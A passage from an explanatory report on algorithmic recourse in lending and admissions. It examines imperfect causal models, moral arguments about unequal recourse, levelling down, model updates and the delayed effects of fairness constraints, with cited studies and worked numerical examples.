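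These calculations use an invented population with one feature and leave out how people would respond to the subsidy. The public would also be paying for a scheme that, by design, does not directly get anyone a loan. For more realistic cases, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest directing help to people whose recourse costs differ most from those of their counterfactual selves, which requires a causal model good enough to identify them.

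### When the causal model is wrong

Nobody has the true causal model of a population of loan applicants, and more data may not provide it. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. In their example, two models use a hidden draw between 0 and K to help determine a third feature. In certain cases the feature equals the draw in one model and K minus the draw in the other. Since all draws are equally likely, the models produce identical data, even in a randomised experiment. But for a person whose draw was 0, changing the first feature leaves the third at 0 under one model and raises it to K under the other. If the bank requires a high value of the third feature, this change works under only one of the models.

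They also simulated loan applications with seven features. Advice based on fitted linear equations worked for only 19% of people when the classifier was a linear logistic regression, 80% when it was a neural network and 94% when it was a random forest. A more cautious method, which averaged over many possible equations and added a safety margin, worked for everyone with all three classifiers. With logistic regression, its actions required about 14% more effort than the best ones under the true equations. Both methods were given the correct causal graph.

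Errors in the model also distort measurements of fairness. In one simulation by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the true, non-linear model gave a causal cost gap of 0.12 and a largest individual difference of 2.41, while a linear approximation gave 0.30 and 3.77. Across their datasets, approximate models sometimes overstated unfairness and sometimes understated it, with no clear pattern, so an auditor could not correct for the error without knowing the true model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) argues more generally that observational data cannot establish whether explanations are fair without causal assumptions.

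Some recent work still takes the causal model as given, including the framework of Avasarala and colleagues, who leave uncertainty about the causal graph to future research. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) addresses that uncertainty. In its mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the least demanding action under each explanation fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt is slightly more demanding but works under either explanation.

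An action that works under every plausible graph may not exist, so Li and colleagues also tried requiring success under only some of them. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, the strict version offered advice to 341 people, and the advice worked for 251. The relaxed version offered advice to 436 people but the advice worked for only 184, so a lender that counted only how many people received advice would prefer the version that helped fewer of them.

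Even the true causal equations would not be enough to predict what happens to a particular person, because background variables can change between applications. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it two weeks later. The student's ability probably stays the same, but their sleep and stress may change. Plečko and colleagues develop methods for learning the effects of advice from records of the same people before and after they act on it. Lenders could collect such records from people who reapply, although these people may differ from those who give up.

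Plain distance has the same problems, because it also depends on a causal assumption. As Karimi and colleagues noted when they proposed minimal interventions, distance-based methods assume either that features don't influence one another or that people can change one and hold the others constant without effort. That assumption is almost certainly wrong for income and savings. An auditor who is unsure of the causal model would do better to calculate the recourse gap under several plausible models and see whether the same group is worse off in all of them.

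## Whether unequal recourse is unfair in itself

An auditor who finds a recourse gap has shown that rejected people in one group need more effort to gain acceptance than those in another. Showing that anyone has wronged them also requires a moral argument. Researchers have offered one about people's ability to plan their lives and another about equality of opportunity.

### Recourse and the ability to plan

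People often make plans with many steps. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so a refused loan can upset the whole plan. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, argue that people can plan this far ahead only if they can expect to recover when a step fails. They use Philip Pettit's idea of a "modally robust" good, one that delivers some benefit across a range of possible situations. A friend, for example, would still favour you if your luck changed. Similarly, someone who has recourse can get an unfavourable decision reversed today, and could do so again if something else went wrong next year.

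For readers who prefer Kantian ethics, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life. A rejected applicant can hardly exercise that capacity without knowing what would change the decision.

On this account, recourse matters even to people the bank accepts. The paper cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 46% of American adults could not have covered a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. An accepted applicant in that position might be rejected after one bad month, a risk that the usual measures of recourse cost do not include.

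Gupta and colleagues also base the value of recourse on agency. They write that a decision eliminates people's agency, and is therefore unjust, if it depends on factors they cannot realistically change. Their separate reason for equalising recourse is that a system might offer one group only token recourse while covertly discriminating against it.

They need that separate reason because the argument from agency supports a feasible route for everyone more clearly than it supports equal routes. If rejected people in one group have to save for two months and those in another for one, both groups can still plan. The argument is strongest where one group has almost no usable route. *From Explanation to Recommendation* proposes a similar standard for recourse, the capability approach, which judges people's situations by what they can really do and become.

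### Effort and circumstances

Equality of opportunity gives a more direct reason to compare groups. In the economist John Roemer's version, it is fair for people to end up worse off because they made less effort, but not because of circumstances they didn't choose. Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi (2019) apply this to classifiers in *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies*. They point out that although equalised odds spreads mistakes evenly between groups, an advantaged person may be able to overturn a mistake easily while a disadvantaged person has to work hard to do so.

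They measure effort by rank within a person's own group. For a feature where more is better,

effort = max(0, Q(x′) − Q(x)),

where x is the person's present value, x′ is the new one, and Q gives a value's rank within the group, from 0 to 1. Suppose a rise from $40,000 to $60,000 takes an older applicant from the 50th percentile of older people to the 70th, and a younger applicant from the 60th percentile of younger people to the 95th. The effort is 0.20 for the older applicant and 0.35 for the younger, because few younger people have ever earned $60,000.

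By this measure, the recourse gap is zero in the earlier example with unequal spreads of income. Rejected older people were on average twice as far short in dollars as rejected younger people. But the cut-off is the 50th percentile of both groups, and the rejected are spread evenly over the percentiles below it, so the average rejected person in either group has to climb 25 percentiles. In general, if the bank decides on a single feature and rejects a share r of a group, the average climb is r/2. Demographic parity makes r the same for both groups, so in such cases it guarantees equal effort by this measure.

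The guarantee no longer holds when there are several features. Heidari and colleagues trained three models to predict students' grades and found that no existing fairness measure they examined fully captured the difference in effort between men and women. Their own results also depended on how large an improvement they asked about, so the same linear model could count as unfair to men, unfair to women or perfectly fair.

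Bell, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity*, add time to the comparison. They imagine a school's gifted programme rejecting two students, Anne and Dawn. Anne's score is just below the cut-off and Dawn's is far below it, probably because of their different backgrounds. Both improve a great deal. Anne gets in on her next attempt, while Dawn applies three more times and still fails. Bell and colleagues take the luck-egalitarian view that people should not lose out because of unlucky circumstances. Since circumstances affect both where people start and how much effort they tend to make, Bell and colleagues want to compare people only with others from similar circumstances.

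### Real differences in qualification

A sceptic can reply that the gap only reflects who can repay. In the income example, every rejected person would default, and treating rejected older people as closer to acceptance would not make them better able to repay.

Gupta and colleagues reject the complaint that equal recourse "lowers the bar for the disadvantaged", because it assumes that the lender set the bar correctly. Their objection is a good reason to check the bar, but it doesn't show that any particular bar is wrong. Heidari and colleagues argue that differences between groups most likely come from social and economic circumstances, not from inherent inferiority. If so, applicants who fall short are not at fault, but they are still likely to default. This is a better argument for helping them, perhaps through subsidies, than for lending to them on easier terms.

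The rank measure also rests on the strong assumption that differences between groups come entirely from circumstances and differences within a group come entirely from effort. A younger applicant whose income fell because of illness would look the same as one who had never tried to earn more.

However, some gaps have nothing to do with qualification. A change may be easy for one person and impossible for another with identical finances. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano question whether an undocumented immigrant could open the savings account that some classifiers reward. A classifier may also reward something irrelevant; they mention a CV-screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared. The sceptic also cannot use differences in qualification to justify the burden on people who would repay but whom the bank rejects by mistake, since they are already qualified. Unequal social burden is therefore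 harder to defend than unequal average recourse among everyone rejected.

### Who has to repair a bad decision

Those mistaken rejections raise a different problem, because recourse leaves the applicant to correct the bank's error. Barrainkua and colleagues call this a misallocation of responsibility. In the report's first lending example, 24 of the 110 rejected applicants would have repaid, so a bank that advised them to earn more would be telling them to fix a problem they don't have.

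Venkatasubramanian and Alfano distinguish recourse in the narrow sense from appeal. If a person's file shows a default that never happened, the remedy is to correct the file. They propose that every rejection letter list the changes that would lead to acceptance and tell people who already meet those conditions how to appeal. This helps when the data are wrong, but the 24 applicants' files may be accurate and the error may be in the classifier's rule. Those applicants would need a way to challenge the prediction itself.

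Advice can also make people blame themselves. A bank that tells someone to double their income implies that it's entirely their fault if they don't. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest a cap on how difficult recourse can be. Above the cap, the letter would still describe the easiest route but say that it is probably too onerous to pursue. Counting the people whose easiest route exceeds the cap would show where society needs deeper reforms. They also want representatives to be able to act for people who can't act for themselves, such as a hospital patient on morphine whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment.

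They expect some readers to object that recourse distracts from poverty and gives disadvantaged people one more task. They answer that we can work on both problems, and that privileged people already have recourse. A wealthy person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket cancelled, and a well-connected one can call in favours to get a job. This is a convincing defence of offering recourse more widely. It is a weaker defence of equalising the average effort recourse takes, which could leave the people with the least time and money doing as much work as before.

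### Equality by making one group worse off

If unequal recourse is unfair in itself, removing it should be an improvement in at least one respect, even if nobody gains. Philosophers call this the levelling-down problem. In the income example, the bank could keep the cut-off for older applicants and raise the one for younger applicants by about $14,400. Rejected people in both groups would then be about $16,000 short of their cut-off on average, closing the recourse gap. The bank would accept 7% of younger applicants instead of 50%, and no older applicant would be better off.

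Barrainkua and colleagues answer with a minimax rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, which aims to make the burden of the worst-off group as small as possible:

minimise the largest value of B(a) over all groups a,

where B(a) is the social burden of group a. The same rule works with population recourse cost. In the example, the older group's cost stays at 0.80, while the younger group's rises from 0.40 to about 1.48. The worst-off group is now worse off than before, so the minimax rule counts the change as a loss.

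The rule also allows a wider gap if the worst-off group gains, as happened in some of the experiments with MISOB. It is a sensible guide for a lender, but anyone who adopts it has largely given up the claim that unequal recourse is unfair in itself, because the test is now whether the worst-off group could have had an easier route. A defender of equality could say that the gap still matters but is outweighed here by other considerations. It is hard to see who benefits from giving the gap that weight, though a large gap is still useful as a warning of the covert discrimination that worried Gupta and colleagues.

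### Limited places and changing models

So far the argument has assumed that people who follow the advice get what they were promised. Bell and colleagues simulated a competition in which they might not. The simulation starts with 1,000 applicants for 100 places. In each of 20 rounds, the 100 people with the highest scores win places and leave, the others may improve their scores, and 100 new applicants arrive. A rejected person learns the current cut-off, but by the time they reach that score, other applicants may have pushed the cut-off higher.

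The strongest applicants in both groups have similar scores. Among the weaker ones, the disadvantaged group starts lower. The table shows the results when its average starting point is three standard deviations lower. The effort ratio compares the total effort per successful person in the disadvantaged group with that in the advantaged group. The extra rounds show how much longer the disadvantaged group took to succeed. The last two columns come from a version that gives each group places in proportion to its size.

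| How hard the disadvantaged group tries | Effort ratio | Extra rounds | Effort ratio, shared places | Extra rounds, shared places |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half as hard as the other group | 1.43 | 2.53 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| Equally hard | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| Twice as hard | 1.61 | −0.17 | 1.67 | −0.05 |

The effort ratio is almost bound to exceed 1, since people who start lower have further to go. The time applicants took to succeed is more informative. Disadvantaged applicants tried twice as hard but succeeded only about a sixth of a round sooner than the others, even though Bell and colleagues report that the selection roughly satisfied demographic parity.

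Sharing out the places removed nearly all of the difference in time. This rule amounts to enforcing demographic parity in every round, so a strict version of the criterion did improve recourse here. But the rule did not reward effort. When members of the disadvantaged group tried twice as hard, they were competing mainly with one another, and their effort ratio went up slightly. Bell and colleagues describe the rule as an improvement in this case too, but their own figures for effort contradict this.

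In one experiment using Gupta and colleagues' training method, the decision boundary shifted round by round until it had completely reversed, so people had to make their features worse to be accepted. Equalising distance to a boundary therefore does not ensure that improving their features helps people get accepted.

All of this comes from invented applicants. Bell and colleagues know of no public dataset of real people acting on recourse, and say that even banks, the standard example, do not seem to give such advice outside the research literature.

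A lender can also invalidate its advice by updating its model. Researchers have proposed "robust" recourse, which recommends a change large enough to satisfy most of the models the lender might use next. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* argues that this puts the whole burden of the update on the applicant. Robust recourse also pushes people towards profiles where accepted cases greatly outnumber rejected ones, and those profiles tend to be typical of the majority. Members of smaller groups then have fewer options and often have to make larger changes, so existing disparities can widen.

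The paper proposes that lenders share the burden. A lender can usually choose among many models with almost the same accuracy. Suppose a bank has ten equally good candidates for its next model, and an applicant who followed the old advice would pass seven of them. If the bank picks at random, the applicant has a 70% chance of a loan. To be certain of one, the applicant would have to do enough extra to satisfy all ten models. The bank could give the same certainty, without losing accuracy, by choosing one of the seven. With thousands of applicants, there may be no model that approves everyone who followed the advice they were given, but the bank can choose the one that approves the most of them. The paper proves that choosing this way helps, and supports its claims with 7,020 experimental runs on 39 datasets.

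Like Wachter and colleagues, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would go further and make the advice binding, perhaps until a stated expiry date. They borrow a principle from European criminal law that applies the milder rule when the law has changed. Applicants who met the old conditions would still be accepted if the lender had tightened them, and would benefit if it had relaxed them. A bank can keep this promise by making more loans, but a school with 100 places would have to turn away someone else, who may have had no advice.

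### Following the advice and repaying the loan

Recourse can also lead to a loan that the borrower cannot repay. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) show in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that advice can make a classifier less accurate even when it makes applicants more likely to repay. Suppose a rejected applicant has a 10% chance of repaying. If the bank rejects everyone like this, it is wrong 10% of the time. The easiest route takes the applicant just to the boundary, where the chance of repaying is 50%, so the bank now accepts and is wrong half the time. If the applicant's score has improved but their ability to repay has not, the bank is wrong 90% of the time.

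In Fokkema and colleagues' main example, the classifier's error starts at just over 10%. If everyone it rejects follows the advice, the error rises to 31% when their chances of repaying improve, and to 50% when those chances don't improve at all. They conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking.

That conclusion is too strong for the case where people truly improve. Of every 100 applicants in the example, about 44 repay a loan and 6 default before anyone follows the advice. Afterwards, about 69 repay and 31 default. A bank that gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default makes the same profit as before, and 25 more people repay. The error rises because rejecting a likely defaulter counts as a success, although it does nothing for the applicant. The 25 extra defaults are a real harm, but whether they outweigh the extra repaid loans depends on how bad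 a default is for the borrower. If nobody's prospects improve, 50 repay and 50 default, and the bank makes no profit.

Experiments on real datasets mostly agreed with the theory. On US census data, the error of logistic regression rose from 21% to 30% under Wachter and colleagues' search method, but the error of boosted trees fell from 15% to 5%. The researchers used another model to estimate the outcomes people would have had after changing their features, because those outcomes are unknown.

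A lender that expects people to follow its advice may also change the rule in advance. Suppose everyone up to $5,000 below an income cut-off will earn the extra money. The lender can then raise the cut-off by $5,000 and still lend to the same people, but some of them will have to earn more first. The lender gains if earning more makes them more likely to repay; otherwise, recourse has only given people more work.

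Equal recourse costs are therefore not enough when comparing groups. If one group's easiest route to approval is to reduce its debts and the other's is to open more credit lines, the costs may be equal while the second group defaults far more often.

### Loans that leave the borrower worse off

Defaults matter for fairness in the decision as well. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what happens to people's credit scores after a bank lends to them. If a person repays with probability p, the expected change in their score is

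p × (gain from repaying) − (1 − p) × (loss from defaulting).

Suppose repaying adds 50 points and defaulting subtracts 100. Borrowers then gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Suppose also that in a disadvantaged group of 100 people, ten have a 90% chance of repaying, ten have 75%, ten have 55%, ten have 40%, and the rest have a lower chance. The bank lends to the safest first.

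| Loans to the group | Lowest chance of repaying among borrowers | Change in the group's average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | +3.5 |
| 20 | 75% | +4.75 |
| 30 | 55% | +3.0 |
| 40 | 40% | −1.0 |

A bank that needs an 80% chance of repayment to make a profit would make 10 loans to the group that demographic parity is meant to help. If demographic parity raises the number to 20, the group gains more. At 30 it still gains, but less than it would have without the constraint. At 40 the constraint harms the group.

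Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers the average score. In some settings demographic parity causes a decline but equal opportunity does not. Decline is less common when the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, because some of the extra loans then go to people who were already good risks.

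In the model, a refusal leaves people's scores unchanged on average, so the model does not directly count the harm to someone who loses a job because they have no car. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how well someone is doing. The result still extends Gupta and colleagues' complaint about fairness criteria that apply only at the moment of decision, because those criteria also leave out what happens next to the people accepted.

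Recourse cost also ignores what happens after acceptance. A $5,000 rise that leads to a loan counts the same whether the borrower repays the loan or defaults. Training for equal recourse could therefore do the same damage as a badly chosen acceptance rate, by moving the decision boundary towards people who are likely to default.

Later effects can also favour fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending policies by how they perform on the population each one creates. A fairer policy may cost the lender money at first but earn it more later if borrowers who repay return with better scores. A Rawlsian version of fairness never lowers either group's acceptance rate. Giving it enough weight benefits the lender too, provided that disadvantaged people who receive loans at the lender's break-even point become less costly to the lender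 than if they had been refused. If the aim is to equalise the groups, which may mean accepting fewer advantaged people, the lender's gain on one group must also exceed its loss on the other.

A lender's gain may not benefit borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues find that a lender that measures its success by accuracy can appear to do better because people have become less qualified. Applicants who are almost certain to default are easy to classify correctly.

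Fairness constraints can also change how hard people try. Heidari and colleagues simulated students who copy successful members of their own group when the reward is worth the effort. A constraint that gives some disadvantaged students better predictions removes their reason to improve, but makes them role models for others. In the simulation, a weak constraint made the qualifications of men and women less separate, but a stronger one left them more separate than at the start.
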